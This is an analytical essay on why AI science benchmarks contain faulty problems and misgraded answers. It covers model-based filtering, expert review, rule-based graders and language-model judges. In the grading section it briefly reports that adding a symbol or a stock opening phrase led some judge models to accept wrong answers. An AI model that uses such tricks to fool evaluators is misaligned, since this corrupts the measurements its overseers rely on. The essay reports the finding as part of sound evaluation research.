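OpenAI tested FrontierScience drafts on its own internal models. Problem writers had to change any olympiad problem that a model solved, and they discarded or largely rewrote any research problem on which a model scored highly. From over 500 olympiad and 200 research problems, OpenAI released 100 and 60 and kept the rest private to watch for contamination. Wang, Lin and colleagues acknowledge that this procedure probably biases the benchmark against OpenAI's models. GPT-5.2 still came first on the olympiad set, with 77% to Gemini 3 Pro's 76%, but a ranking that close could easily have been different if another company's models had been used as the filter.

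Unlike the teams behind the other benchmarks, CritPt's coordinators and authors avoided choosing problems according to how one particular model behaved, partly to keep comparisons between models fair. They did study model responses to find loopholes and unclear wording, usually over three or more rounds of revision and up to ten for the most complex problems.

### How the filter concentrates errors

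Suppose authors write 1,000 drafts, and 50 of them (5%) have a wrong reference answer. Models solve 80% of the 950 sound drafts, so the filter removes 760 and keeps 190. Models match the wrong answer on only 2% of the 50 faulty drafts, so the filter removes 1 and keeps 49. The benchmark now has 239 problems, of which 49, or 20.5%, are faulty.

Nobody made any new mistakes along the way. The filter removed most of the sound problems and almost none of the faulty ones. With *e*, *p* and *m* as before (the share of faulty problems, the share of sound ones that models solve, and the chance of matching a faulty answer), the faulty share after filtering is

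$$e' = \frac{e(1-m)}{e(1-m) + (1-e)(1-p)}$$

The table keeps *e* at 5% and *m* at 2% and changes only the strength of the models.

| Sound drafts that models solve | Sound survivors | Faulty survivors | Faulty share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 475 | 49 | 9.4% |
| 80% | 190 | 49 | 20.5% |
| 95% | 47.5 | 49 | 50.8% |
| 99% | 9.5 | 49 | 83.8% |

As models improve, the filter removes more of the sound problems while the same number of faulty ones pass, so the same drafting error rate leaves a larger share of the benchmark faulty. When models solve 95% of the sound drafts, about half of the resulting benchmark is faulty. Keeping that share at 5% with models that strong would require that no more than about one draft in 370 have a wrong answer.

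Here *p* is the share of sound drafts that at least one filter model solves. Adding models to the filter raises *p* even if no single model improves, so keeping only problems that six models all fail leaves a higher share of flawed problems than keeping those that one model fails.

About 19% of the logged attempts to write problems for Humanity's Last Exam got past the models, slightly less than the 24% of drafts that survive in the example. If 5% of the attempts had wrong answers and the models gave the same wrong answer for 2% of those, about 26% of the 13,000 problems that reached reviewers would have been faulty. This is an illustration rather than an estimate, because the real drafting error rate is unknown and many attempts were probably new versions of the same problem.

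Revising a problem until models fail can also produce faulty problems. Authors stop at the first version that models get wrong, whether that version is hard or the last revision introduced an error. If each revision has a 5% chance of introducing an unnoticed error, 23% of problems are faulty after five revisions, even before the filter removes any sound ones.

Grader errors accumulate in the same way. If GPT-4o wrongly rejected a correct response because of its form, the problem counted as one the model had failed to solve. Filtering therefore favors problems whose answers are hard to compare, and these are likely to cause grading errors later too.

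An ambiguous problem differs a little from one with a wrong answer, because some models may choose the reading the author intended, and the draft is then dropped. It is more likely to survive if the author intended the less natural reading, since all the models then tend to choose the other one. So the filter keeps the ambiguities most likely to mislead a careful reader.

Later checks of the physics benchmarks fit this account but don't prove it. Ansari and colleagues found defects in 30 of the 50 problems in CMT-Benchmark, which used a filter, and in 21 of the 56 they checked in CritPt, which did not select against a particular model. But CritPt's problems also went through more rounds of expert review, which alone could explain the difference. CritPt's 38% defect rate also shows that people who write research-level problems make many mistakes even without such a filter.

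### Paying authors to defeat models

The arithmetic assumes that authors write problems without trying to pass the filter, but authors who know the rule can write problems specifically to make models fail. Humanity's Last Exam offered prizes and co-authorship only to people whose problems the models failed. This gave them an incentive to write misleading problems, which take less time to write than deep ones.

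One much-mocked question asked which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002 as a share of all terrestrial matter, and its reference answer is oganesson. In a comment on *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers are likely wrong*, a post that reported an outside audit, Metacelsus cited the question as evidence that authors had optimized for "gotchas" rather than depth.

Most chemists would answer radon, the rarest noble gas in nature. Oganesson is an artificial element, and physicists in Russia detected one or perhaps two atoms of it in 2002, each lasting about a millisecond. It is in the noble gas column of the periodic table, but calculations suggest that it would be solid at room temperature and more reactive than its neighbors. The date in the question hints at oganesson for anyone who knows this history. A model that answers "radon" has missed a piece of trivia or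 declined to call one short-lived atom a gas, and neither is much evidence of how well the model knows chemistry.

Phan and colleagues had anticipated part of this criticism. They told reviewers that a problem isn't necessarily good just because models fail it, and they relied on human review to remove the bad ones. However, they deliberately allowed some trivia and riddles. Their guidelines asked for graduate-level problems but let reviewers accept an easier one if models couldn't answer it, so a model's failure could substitute for graduate-level difficulty.

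After the outside audit, they argued more specifically that some answers come from contributors' research experience, so a critic can't confirm them by searching the literature, and that some multiple-choice problems ask for the most plausible option, not a perfect one. They also found that a single reviewer raises more objections than a panel of reviewers who hear the side of the problem's author, and estimated that experts dispute 15.4% of the public set.

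This is a fair point about how to count errors, but it is less convincing as a defense of the problems. An answer based on unpublished experience may well be right, but users of the benchmark can't verify it, and a model that follows the published evidence is marked wrong. The argument also doesn't help defend the noble gas question, which involves no research experience and has no answer options.

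Money is probably not the main cause, though, because the Harvard students were working for a course and they also looked for models' weak spots. Any rule that accepts only problems that models fail rewards authors for finding those weak spots. Whether this does harm depends on which weak spots they find. Recognizing a disguised equation is a skill that applied mathematicians need, but a question with a misleading premise can fool them too.

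### Keeping hard problems without keeping the errors

The simplest remedy is to accept some problems that models solve. In the worked example, the filter discarded 761 drafts, and only one of them was faulty. This fault rate is far lower than the benchmark's, because a model that reaches the author's answer by itself has confirmed it. Makers could therefore keep problems that one model out of several solves, or that a model solves on one attempt out of four, since these are still hard.

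Some of the models used to filter questions for Humanity's Last Exam later solved problems they had failed at submission, and o1 scored 8.0% on the final set. Phan and colleagues attributed this to randomness in model responses and chose to keep such problems.

HARDMath2 used a weak model as its filter, which has a similar effect. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 8.5% on the finished benchmark, and the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash Thinking scored 60.1%. The stronger model thus confirmed more than half of the reference answers, which it could not have done as the filter because the problems it solved would have been removed. However, a benchmark filtered this way saturates sooner.

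A matching answer doesn't prove that the problem is well posed. In CMT-Benchmark, all 17 models that Pan and colleagues tested failed the same 18 of the 50 problems, and Ansari and colleagues later found defects in 30 of the 50. If the problems hadn't changed in between, at least 12 of the defective ones had each been solved by at least one model. Those models may have guessed which reading the author intended. Selecting for agreement therefore protects better against wrong answers than against missing assumptions.

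The more thorough remedy is to have a second expert solve every surviving problem without seeing the reference answer. The filter reduces this work from 1,000 drafts to 239 in the example. If the second solver catches 90% of the wrong answers, about 5 of the 49 remain, and 2.5% of the benchmark is faulty. Even this remedy becomes less effective as models improve. If they solve 95% of the sound drafts, 9.4% of the benchmark is faulty after the same check.

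Ansari and colleagues showed that experts can independently solve even research-level physics problems. The physicists did not have CritPt's official answers, so they derived their own. But the work is slow. Phan and colleagues had students fully solve only a sample of their 2,500 problems, and re-solving all of them at two hours each would take 5,000 hours.

In some fields a computer can do much of the checking. Each Harvard student had to submit a notebook that solved the problem numerically and compared the result with the student's formula, and other students then checked both. This catches mistakes in the derivation, but it may not catch a misprint like the missing prime, because the notebook solves the equation the student had in mind, even if the written one differs.

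Benchmark makers can also use the responses they collect during filtering to find errors in reference answers. A filter records only whether a response matches the reference answer. If several models agree with each other and disagree with the author, that is a reason to check the author's work before accepting the problem. The Harvard students did something similar when they compared a model's reasoning with their own solutions. The check needs no new model runs, but someone who knows the subject well enough to tell when the author is wrong still has to read the responses.

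## Expert review before release

A model filter raises the share of faulty problems in a benchmark, so someone who knows the field has to find them before release. Benchmark makers use the term "expert review" for anything from a five-minute read to several days of independent work.

### Reading, solving, revising and settling disputes

The quickest form of review is to read the problem alongside the author's solution. Humanity's Last Exam allowed an estimated three to five minutes per question for this. In that time a reader can spot an undefined symbol, a question with no definite answer, or an answer in the wrong units. A reader who checks every step will also catch algebra mistakes. CFE-Bench's annotators spent about two hours per problem on such checks and revisions. But even a careful reader who follows the author's solution doesn't find out how someone without it would have approached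 the problem.

A stronger check is to solve the problem blind. The reviewer gets only what a model would get, works out an answer and then compares it with the author's. If the answers differ, the reviewer knows that somebody made a mistake, but not who. Blind solving also tests the wording, because a solver who has to fill in a missing assumption may choose a different one from the author. The time it takes depends on the problem. Experts needed about 24 minutes for each of the machine-generated questions on machine learning and finance, while a typical problem in FrontierMath, a benchmark of research-style mathematics, takes a specialist several hours and the hardest take days.

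The author can then revise the problem and send it to another expert, who also solves it blind. This roughly doubles the reviewing time, but it catches errors that the revision introduced and shows whether the new wording is clear to a newcomer. The original reviewer can't judge the clarity well because they already know what the author meant.

When a reviewer and an author still disagree, they can exchange arguments, or a third expert can decide. This step takes time only on the disputed problems, though these tend to be the slowest to resolve. It separates reviewers' mistakes from authors' mistakes, but it doesn't catch errors that nobody has disputed.

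### How GPQA validated its questions

GPQA's procedure became the model for later expert-written benchmarks. David Rein and colleagues recruited specialists to write and validate GPQA's questions. The writer of each question explained why the correct option was right and the others wrong.

An expert validator from the same field then answered the question without seeing the stored answer, read the writer's explanation and sent comments. The writer could then revise the question. A second expert validator answered the revised version in the same way. Finally, three non-experts, who had or were pursuing PhDs in other fields, each tried the question. They had to spend at least 15 minutes on it, with full access to the web but no AI assistants.

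Writers earned bonuses when the expert validators answered correctly and when the non-experts failed. This is a better incentive than a prize for writing questions that models get wrong. A writer whose question has a wrong stored answer or a misleading premise will probably lose the bonus for expert agreement, whereas the same fault helps a question pass a filter that rejects questions models can answer.

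The expert validators chose the stored answer to GPQA questions 65% of the time. Rein and colleagues attributed about a quarter of the disagreements to validators' mistakes, because the validators read the explanation and recognized that they had made a clear mistake. Counting those cases raises the figure to 74%. The remaining 26% of answers aren't all evidence of faulty questions, since a validator who works on one branch of chemistry may be unable to answer or judge a question about another. Still, even a careful process left many questions without clear confirmation from a given expert.

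Rein and colleagues used these results to select the 198-question Diamond subset. A question qualified if both experts chose the stored answer and most of the non-experts did not. It could also qualify if the second expert answered wrongly but then clearly described the mistake.

Requiring two experts to match a question's stored answer removes most faulty questions but also discards many sound ones. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 four-option questions have a wrong stored answer, and that an expert picks the truly correct option 60% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other three at random. The expert then matches the stored answer on 540 of the 900 sound questions and about 13 of the 100 faulty ones, so keeping only the matches cuts the faulty share from 10% to 2.4%. If a second such expert also has to match, about 324 sound and 2 faulty questions survive. The faulty share falls to about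 0.5%, but the makers have discarded almost two-thirds of their sound questions. Letting an expert admit a mistake recovers some of them.

The example treats the two experts' mistakes as unrelated, but on ambiguous questions they often aren't. The answer options can also hide an ambiguity, because an expert whose result isn't listed would naturally look for a convention that produces one of the options. If CritPt's honeycomb problem had four options, two blind solvers could both miss the ambiguity, since anyone who started with the wrong convention would be off by a factor of four, notice, and switch.

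### A few minutes per question in Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam followed GPQA's sequence of review, revision and second review, but without the blind solving. Reviewers held graduate degrees and picked submissions in their own domain. In the first round, one to three reviewers scored each question from 0 (discard) to 5 (top-notch) and wrote feedback that the contributor could use to improve it.

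Phan and colleagues told reviewers to check whether the answer "makes sense as a possible response to the question". Reviewers could skip this check if they lacked the background or if solving the question would take more than five minutes. If they doubted an answer, they could mark the question "Unsure". They also had to confirm that the models' answers were wrong, because the automatic comparison sometimes rejected correct ones.

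For the second round, the organizers chose reviewers whose earlier feedback had been thorough. These reviewers saw the first-round comments when they scored each question again, so their scores were not independent of the first round. The organizers made the final selection.

Both scoring scales mostly measure difficulty, originality and presentation. Only the "Unsure" rating in the first round mentions whether the answer is right. A reviewer could give a 5 to a question with a wrong answer if they found it deep, well written and too long to solve.

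Three five-minute reviews for each of the 13,000 questions that passed the model screening come to 3,250 hours, about the same as CritPt spent on 71 problems. Blind solving at two hours per question would have taken 26,000 hours. Five-minute reviews were a sensible way to sort thousands of submissions, but they could not establish that the answers were correct.

Phan and colleagues did examine samples more closely before release. Reviewers from leading US research universities audited 300 questions, and the question writers could reply to any objection. The audit identified warning signs, such as open-ended formats, answers that depended on rounded numbers, and writers with low acceptance rates. The organizers removed or revised other questions with these signs, then audited a new sample of 300. From this process, they estimated that experts dispute 15.4% of the public set. With 300 questions,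 sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 11% to 20%.

Fixing whole categories based on a sample takes little effort and suits visible faults. A well-formed question with a wrong answer has no visible fault, so the error stays in the benchmark unless the question happens to be in the sample.

In a later review of biology, chemistry and health questions, Phan and colleagues also measured how much a panel changes the outcome. The disagreement rate was 25% when one dissenting expert was enough to flag a question, and 18% when several reviewers considered it and its author could respond. Discussion therefore removed more than a quarter of the flags, in some cases because one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper that settled the matter. However, some of the withdrawn objections may have been right, since authors have an interest in defending their questions.

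### FrontierMath: from 5% to 42%

The research institute Epoch AI used more demanding review for FrontierMath, launched in November 2024 with problems from over 60 mathematicians. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) reports that expert mathematicians peer-reviewed every problem, verifying the answer, looking for ambiguities, rating the difficulty and checking that nobody could guess the answer without doing the mathematics. Epoch AI then arranged second reviews of a random subsample and found that about 1 problem in 20 needed correction. Besiroglu and colleagues compared this rate to ImageNet's and promised more expert review and larger rewards for reporting errors.

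The estimate stayed low for a year and a half.

| Date | Share of problems with errors | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | About 5% | Second human review of a random subsample |
| October 2025 | 7% at release, 2% known and still uncorrected | Original estimate as restated by Epoch AI, and errors found since |
| May 2026 | About a third | Problems flagged in an AI-assisted review |
| June 2026 | 42% | Problems corrected or removed in version 2 |

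Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* documents the June update, which corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338 of the original 350. Epoch AI changed or removed 128 of the 300 problems in Tiers 1–3 (43%) and 19 of the 50 research-level problems in Tier 4 (38%), so the hardest problems were not more error-prone. They were harder to repair, though, as Epoch AI removed 7 of the 19 faulty problems in Tier 4 but only 5 of the 128 in the lower tiers.

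In its newsletter, *The Epoch Brief* (2026), Epoch AI described the faults as "small but critical". All models scored higher on the corrected version, but their ranking stayed similar. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the leader at the time, scored 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4.

The low estimate had already affected how people read the scores. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* combined well over a hundred runs of different models and found that 165 of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3 had been solved at least once. Extrapolation suggested that many more runs would raise this to at most 70%. Epoch AI allowed 10% for faulty problems, which it considered conservative, and concluded that the other 20% were probably out of reach of current models.

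That left 125 problems that no model had solved in any run. Eight months later, Epoch AI corrected or removed 128 problems in the same tiers. The two groups probably overlap a great deal, though not completely, because models can match the stored answer to some faulty problems and fail some sound ones. Many of the problems that seemed too hard for models may therefore have been faulty.

In October, Epoch AI gave GPT-5 100 more attempts at each of ten randomly chosen problems that no other model had solved. GPT-5 had already failed all 32 of its earlier attempts, and it failed all the new ones too. This now looks like a warning that the stored answers might be wrong, although the result would be the same if the problems were far too hard for GPT-5.

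### Why the first estimate was so low

In announcing the corrected version, Epoch AI didn't explain the gap between 5% and 42%. Bad luck in choosing the subsample is unlikely to be the reason. If 42% of the problems were faulty, even a random sample of 20 would contain fewer than two of them only about once in 3,500 draws. Epoch AI also added problems after the first estimate, but they would have to be far worse than the originals to explain the gap.

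More likely, the second reviewers missed most of the faults. If the true share in their subsample was about 42%, they caught roughly one in eight. The number of faults a second reviewer finds is a lower limit on the number present, and that limit can be very low when both reviewers work in the same way.

Outsiders also could not correct the estimate because Epoch AI published only 12 of the problems. OpenAI, which funded the benchmark, had access to many of the others.

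Even a published problem could stay wrong for a long time. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* recorded a correction to the statement of one of the public problems. Several models had been giving the right answer to the problem as printed, but the author had intended a different problem with a different answer. Human readers had evidently been reading it as the author intended.

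### What AI-assisted checking added

In May 2026, Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. Epoch AI believed that most of the flags were valid and had people review them before it changed the benchmark. It did not describe how the AI review worked, but the improvement in models between 2024 and 2026 largely explains why the review succeeded.

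At launch, none of the six models that Epoch AI tested solved more than 2% of the problems. If 42% of the problems are faulty, and a model solves 2% of the sound ones and none of the faulty ones, then a mismatch with the stored answer raises the chance that a problem is faulty from 42% to 42.5%, which is too little to make the check useful. For a model that solves 87% of the sound problems, the same mismatch raises the chance to 85%, which is high enough to justify an afternoon of a mathematician's time. The models had in effect become good enough to be blind solvers, and they could attempt every problem many times.

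*Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) improved error detection on many test sets by having several AI verifiers check the same proof separately and rejecting the proof if any of them reported an error. In the cases examined, most of the stronger models' "false negatives" came from wrong labels in the original datasets.

This rule also produces false alarms. If each check catches 30% of the errors and wrongly flags 5% of the sound problems, five independent checks catch 83% of the errors but flag 23% of the sound problems. The method is therefore good for choosing which problems an expert should review, but not for deciding which to delete.

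The first batch of flags also missed at least 30 of the problems that Epoch AI later changed or removed. It covered about a third of the 350 problems, or about 117, and Epoch AI changed or removed 147. Some of the missed problems may have had less serious faults.

### Why experts miss errors

An expert who can see the author's solution only has to judge whether the argument is plausible, which is much easier than producing one. Each step looks reasonable after the one before it, and unstated assumptions are easy to miss. Referees read scientific papers in much the same way. *To Err Is Human* (2025) used an AI system to check published AI papers and counted an average of 4.7 objective mistakes per paper. Of these, 54% were mathematical, including wrong formulas and invalid derivations. Some of the flagged mistakes may not be real, but the results suggest that errors often survive expert review.

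A reviewer who solves a problem without seeing the author's solution may still share the author's habits. Two physicists trained in the same tradition may fill a gap in the problem the same way without noticing it. To notice it, a reviewer has to come from a group that uses another convention, or read the text as literally as the models read the misprinted FrontierMath problem. Agreement between two experts is therefore weaker evidence that a problem is fully specified when they come from the same research group.

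Expertise is also narrower than job titles suggest. Timothy Gowers, who won the Fields Medal in mathematics, looked at some of FrontierMath's research-level problems before launch. He said that they were "all not really in my area" and looked like things he had no idea how to solve. A mathematician in that position can confirm that a problem is difficult, but not that its answer is right. The instructions for Humanity's Last Exam allowed for this by letting reviewers skip answers outside their knowledge. Fewer people can check a problem in a narrower subject, so the best available reviewer is more likely to have to trust the author.

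### How many reviewers and how many rounds

Adding reviewers of the same kind brings rapidly diminishing returns. Suppose a benchmark contains 100 errors, and each reviewer who reads the author's solution has a 50% chance of catching each of 60 of them. These reviewers can't catch the other 40, which depend on a convention they share with the author. On average, one reviewer catches 30 errors, two catch 45, and three catch 52 or 53, and no number of them catches more than 60. A fourth would add about 4, while a reviewer from outside the group who catches half of the other 40 would add 20.

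CritPt, FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam all had further expert checks after a first round of review, but many disputed or faulty problems remained in each.

The evidence supports changing what reviewers do more than it supports adding reviewers. At least one expert from the right subfield should solve each problem without seeing the answer. If the author then changes the wording, a new expert should solve the changed version, since the edit can introduce a misprint. Reviewers should discuss disputes with the author, as the drop from 25% to 18% in Humanity's Last Exam suggests, but preferably someone other than the author should make the decision.

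Blind solving takes a lot of expert time when the problems are hard. At eight hours per problem, one blind solution for each of FrontierMath's 350 problems would take 2,800 hours, and a second would take as many again. If an AI review flags a third of the problems and experts solve only those, the first pass takes about 930 hours. The benchmark's makers should use some of the hours saved to check a random sample of the unflagged problems, because the errors that remain there are ones that both the authors and the models make.

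## Grading the answers

A grader can give the wrong verdict even when the problem is sound and the reference answer is right. Science benchmarks mostly grade closed problems, which have a definite final answer, in one of four ways: multiple choice, matching a number or string, comparing formulas with algebra software, or asking a language model to judge. Programming benchmarks instead run the model's code against a test suite. The more freely a model can write its answer, the more the grader has to interpret, and the more ways it can make a mistake.

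### Multiple choice

Grading a multiple-choice answer only requires comparing two letters, so grader errors are rare. But a right answer is weaker evidence of understanding, because solvers can reach it by elimination or by matching patterns, as Qiu, Guo and colleagues (2025) point out in *PHYBench*.

They also reprint a GPQA problem that illustrates this. It concerns a depolarizing channel, a model of noise that randomly disturbs a quantum state $\rho$. The problem specifies the channel by four matrices that contain a noise strength $p$, and asks for the formula of the channel. Multiplying out the matrices gives

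$$E(\rho) = \left(1-\tfrac{3p}{4}\right)\rho + \tfrac{p}{4}\left(X\rho X + Y\rho Y + Z\rho Z\right)$$

This formula isn't among the options, but a solver can find the reference answer in seconds. Two options contain $\rho^2$, which never appears in such a channel. In a third, the weights add up to $1-p/4$, but they must add up to 1. The remaining option has weights of $1-p$ and $p/3$, and it is right only if $p$ is defined differently than in the problem statement. A model can get the point by elimination without anyone noticing the mismatch.

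### Matching numbers and formulas by rule

The simplest grader for a free answer checks whether the model's number falls within a chosen tolerance of the reference answer. The grading instructions for FrontierScience's olympiad problems allow rounding to one decimal place, so 6.69 matches 6.7. Read literally, this rule would also match 0.03 with 0.04, since both round to 0.0. A tolerance set as a percentage of the reference answer avoids this.

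Differences in units and notation also make answers hard to grade. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples of equivalent answers, "3 hours" and "180 minutes", and $0.5\pi$ and 90°. Programmers can write a rule for each such case, but they can't foresee them all.

Huang and colleagues sampled 1,000 problems from each of four mathematics collections and ran three widely used rule-based checkers on models' answers. GPT-4o labelled which answers were correct, and its labels agreed closely with human judgments on 1,000 examples. Over 99% of the answers that the checkers accepted were correct. But on average the checkers accepted only 86% of the correct answers, and only 78% on the hardest collection. On a set of general science problems, one checker accepted only 47% of the correct answers.

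The checkers also rejected more correct answers from stronger models. Huang and colleagues explain that only strong models solve the problems with complicated answers, which rules handle worst. In the formula for a flawed score, *g* (the share of correct answers that the grader rejects) therefore rises with *p* (the share of sound problems that the model solves). Suppose one model solves 70% of the sound problems and the grader rejects 2% of its correct answers, while a better model solves 80% and the grader rejects 14%. Leaving faulty problems aside, they score 68.6% and 68.8%, so almost all of the improvement disappears from the scores.

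### Why the correct rope tension scored zero

In PHYBench's problem about a rope around three balls, GPT-5.6-Sol answered $P/(3\sqrt{6})$ and the reference answer was $(\sqrt{6}/18)P$. These are equal, because multiplying the top and bottom of the first by $\sqrt{6}$ gives $\sqrt{6}P/18$.

PHYBench grades with a score called Expression Edit Distance. A program extracts the model's final formula, translates it into the format of SymPy, an algebra package, and simplifies it. It does the same with the reference answer. It then represents each formula as a tree, in which every number, symbol and operation is a node, and counts the fewest nodes that it must insert, delete or change to turn one tree into the other. Dividing that count by the size of the reference tree gives $r$, and the score is

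$$\text{score} = \begin{cases} 100 & \text{if } r = 0 \\ 60 - 100r & \text{if } 0 < r < 0.6 \\ 0 & \text{if } r > 0.6 \end{cases}$$

Qiu and colleagues estimate that 500 problems graded with partial credit separate models about as well as 1,500 problems marked right or wrong.

Edit distance compares how formulas are written, so it can be large even when two formulas are equal. The reference answer is written as a product of $\sqrt{6}/18$ and $P$, which gives a tree with six nodes: a multiplication, a division, a square root, 6, 18 and $P$. The model's answer also has six nodes, but with a division at the top. Turning the first tree into the second takes six edits (delete the division, 18 and $P$, then insert 3, a division and $P$ in their new places), so $r = 1$ and the score is zero.

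Simplifying first is supposed to prevent this. SymPy automatically rewrites $1/\sqrt{6}$ as $\sqrt{6}/6$, so if both formulas had reached it intact, the trees would have matched and the answer would have scored 100. The fault was therefore probably in an earlier step, though Ansari and colleagues, who found the case, don't say which. PHYBench gives zero whenever extraction, translation or calculation fails. Qiu and colleagues blame the model for such failures because it used the wrong format. That may be fair when a model writes garbled formulas, but the same rule gives zero to a physicist's correct answer if the translation program can't read it.

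Some wrong answers score higher. If the reference answer is $2L\sin\omega t$ and a model answers $2L\sin 2\omega t$, the program has to insert one node into a tree of seven, so the model's answer scores about 46.

Other rule-based graders make similar mistakes. One problem in PRISM-Physics, a set of advanced physics problems, is about a diver's motion from the board into the water. The grader rejected an answer that differed from the reference only in notation. For example, the model wrote $x(t)$ for the depth where the reference had $x$, and $T \approx 1.43$ s where the reference had $T = 1.43$ s. The physicist who reviewed the case for Ansari and colleagues noted that the model's answer and the reference were identical.

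### A language model as judge

A language model acting as a judge can recognize that 180 minutes is 3 hours without a rule for it, but model judges tend to accept wrong answers. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on automatic graders, cites a model judge that accepted 33.6% of the wrong answers on a set of 500 mathematics problems and rejected 16.2% of the correct ones. Another judge accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. Some model judges are also easy to fool. On average, adding a single symbol or a stock opening phrase led Llama-3-70B, an older open model, to accept 80.6% of wrong answers, compared with 6.0% for OpenAI's o1.

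How accurately a model grades answers depends partly on what it is shown. Gao and colleagues tested this on CFE-Bench, the benchmark built from university course material. They had Gemini 3 Flash answer the 305 text-only problems and asked experts to mark each answer right or wrong. Then they had a small OpenAI model grade the same answers in three ways. The last two columns of the table give the average number of wrong verdicts.

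| What the judge compares | Agreement with experts | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full response with the instructor's full solution | 89.7% | 11.0 | 20.5 |
| Full response with annotated final values | 96.7% | 1.5 | 8.5 |
| Extracted values with annotated final values | 98.0% | 4.75 | 1.25 |

In the third method, which CFE-Bench uses, experts first list the quantities that a solver has to find in each problem, and give each one a name, a type (number, formula or other), a short description and its correct value. In the problem about the block and the puck, the only quantity is $x$. Its type is "formula", its description is the minimum distance between the block and the wall, and its value is $L\sqrt{m/M}$.

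The judge then works in two steps. First, it receives the problem, the model's response, and the name, type and description of each quantity, but not the correct values. It copies out the model's value for each quantity, or writes "null" if the response doesn't contain one. Second, it decides whether each extracted value is equivalent to the correct one, which it is shown at this step. It is instructed to accept 0.5 for 1/2 and 100 cm for 1 m. An answer counts as correct only if every quantity matches.

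Gao and colleagues give three reasons why judges accept wrong answers when they compare whole solutions. Many correct intermediate steps can make a wrong final value easy to overlook. A judge shown the instructor's solution may treat the instructor's result as the model's intended answer. A fluent, coherent explanation makes a small algebraic slip less noticeable. Extraction avoids these problems because the judge sees only two short values in the second step.

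The grading mistakes affect the score less than you would expect from the agreement rates, because wrong acceptances and wrong rejections partly cancel out. The full-solution comparison raised the model's score by about 3 points, and the extraction method lowered it by about 1. But even when the overall score is nearly right, some individual answers are misgraded, so the results are a poor guide to which problems the model can solve.

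Extraction may cause errors with units. The judge is told to strip units from numbers in the first step, but to allow for different units in the second. If a model answers "100 cm" and the reference answer is 1 m, the judge may compare 100 with 1. This may be one reason extraction rejected more correct answers than the comparison of full responses with annotated values. The test also used answers from only one model, so the 98% may not hold for models that write differently.

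A strong judge can still reject a correct answer. One problem in Humanity's Last Exam asks for the force between the ends of a polymer chain at small separations. GPT-5.6-Sol gave a formula with an extra exponential factor, which is almost exactly 1 there, and then wrote out the simplified form. It also put a minus sign in front to show the force is attractive. The judge marked the answer wrong, although Ansari and colleagues' reviewer found that it agreed with the reference answer.

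### Two judges, two rankings

Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, measured how much the choice of judge matters. They started from Omni-MATH, a benchmark of 4,428 olympiad-level mathematics problems. A mathematician edited 647 of them and removed 247 that were broken or that needed a picture, a proof or an estimate. Five models answered the remaining 4,181. Two judges then graded the same answers: GPT-5 mini, and Omni-Judge, a low-cost open model that Omni-MATH's makers had trained for the job.

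| Model | Score from GPT-5 mini | Score from Omni-Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.9% | 83.4% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 86.9% | 87.0% |
| GPT-5 | 84.5% | 83.5% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 83.0% | 77.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.3% | 74.9% |

By Omni-Judge's scores, Kimi K2 Thinking is clearly the best of the five models at mathematics and Gemini 3 Pro is third. With the other judge, Gemini 3 Pro comes first by three points.

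GPT-5's two scores differ by only one point, but the judges gave different verdicts on 338 of its answers, or 8%. Two mathematicians examined 100 of these and found a fault in the problem or its reference answer in 14 cases. In the other 86, Omni-Judge was wrong 96.4% of the time, usually because it failed to see that two answers were equal. It rejected $(3+\sqrt{93})/6$, for example, when the reference answer was $1/2+\sqrt{93}/6$. The sample can't show mistakes that both judges made, so GPT-5 mini's error rate remains unknown.

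The judges' scores differed most on hard problems. Gemini 3 Pro's two scores differed by 3.3 points on the easiest quarter of the problems and by 12.0 points on the hardest. The gap also grew steadily with difficulty for DeepSeek v3.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. For GPT-5 and Kimi K2 Thinking, Omni-Judge gave lower scores than GPT-5 mini on the easiest problems and higher scores on the hardest.

One reason is that the answers to hard problems are themselves hard to compare. The reference answer to one problem was a sum,

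$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min(n+1-i,\;2i-1)$$

and GPT-5 gave $n(n+1)/3$, rounded up to a whole number. The two are equal for every $n$, but seeing this takes a short proof. Omni-Judge rejected the answer. GPT-5 mini worked through the algebra and accepted it. A judge of such problems therefore needs some of the ability that the benchmark is testing.

A better judge doesn't fix a wrong reference answer, though. One problem asks for all pairs of positive whole numbers $m$ and $n$ for which $mn-1$ divides $m^2+n^2$. The reference answer lists four pairs, but there are infinitely many, including 9 and 2 (17 divides 85). GPT-5 described all of them. GPT-5 mini followed its instructions to trust the reference answer and marked this wrong. Omni-Judge marked it correct, but only because it treated GPT-5's answer and the four pairs as equivalent.

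### Rubrics for research questions

Some research questions can't be answered with one number or formula. One problem in the research half of FrontierScience is about how chemists make a particular conducting polymer and why it behaves as it does, and a good answer takes several paragraphs. OpenAI grades these answers with a *rubric*, a list of things a good answer should contain, with points for each.

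The scientist who writes a problem also writes its 10-point rubric, and at least two other experts review both. Each rubric item is supposed to describe something a grader can check objectively. In a problem about waves in a plasma, for example, one item gives 1 point for the correct general formula for the wave's frequency, and another gives 1.5 points for deriving the condition that makes the wave unstable. GPT-5 is given the problem, the rubric and the response, and it grades each item and adds up the points. A response with at least 7 points counts as a success, and a model's score is its success rate over 30 runs.

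Rubrics give credit for intermediate steps, so they can show where a derivation went wrong. But they can also penalize a good answer for leaving something out. The polymer problem asks why the chemists chose their molybdenum catalyst. To earn the point, a response has to say that molybdenum catalysts react faster than ruthenium ones with this kind of starting material. A chemist who gave a sound reason without mentioning ruthenium would lose the point.

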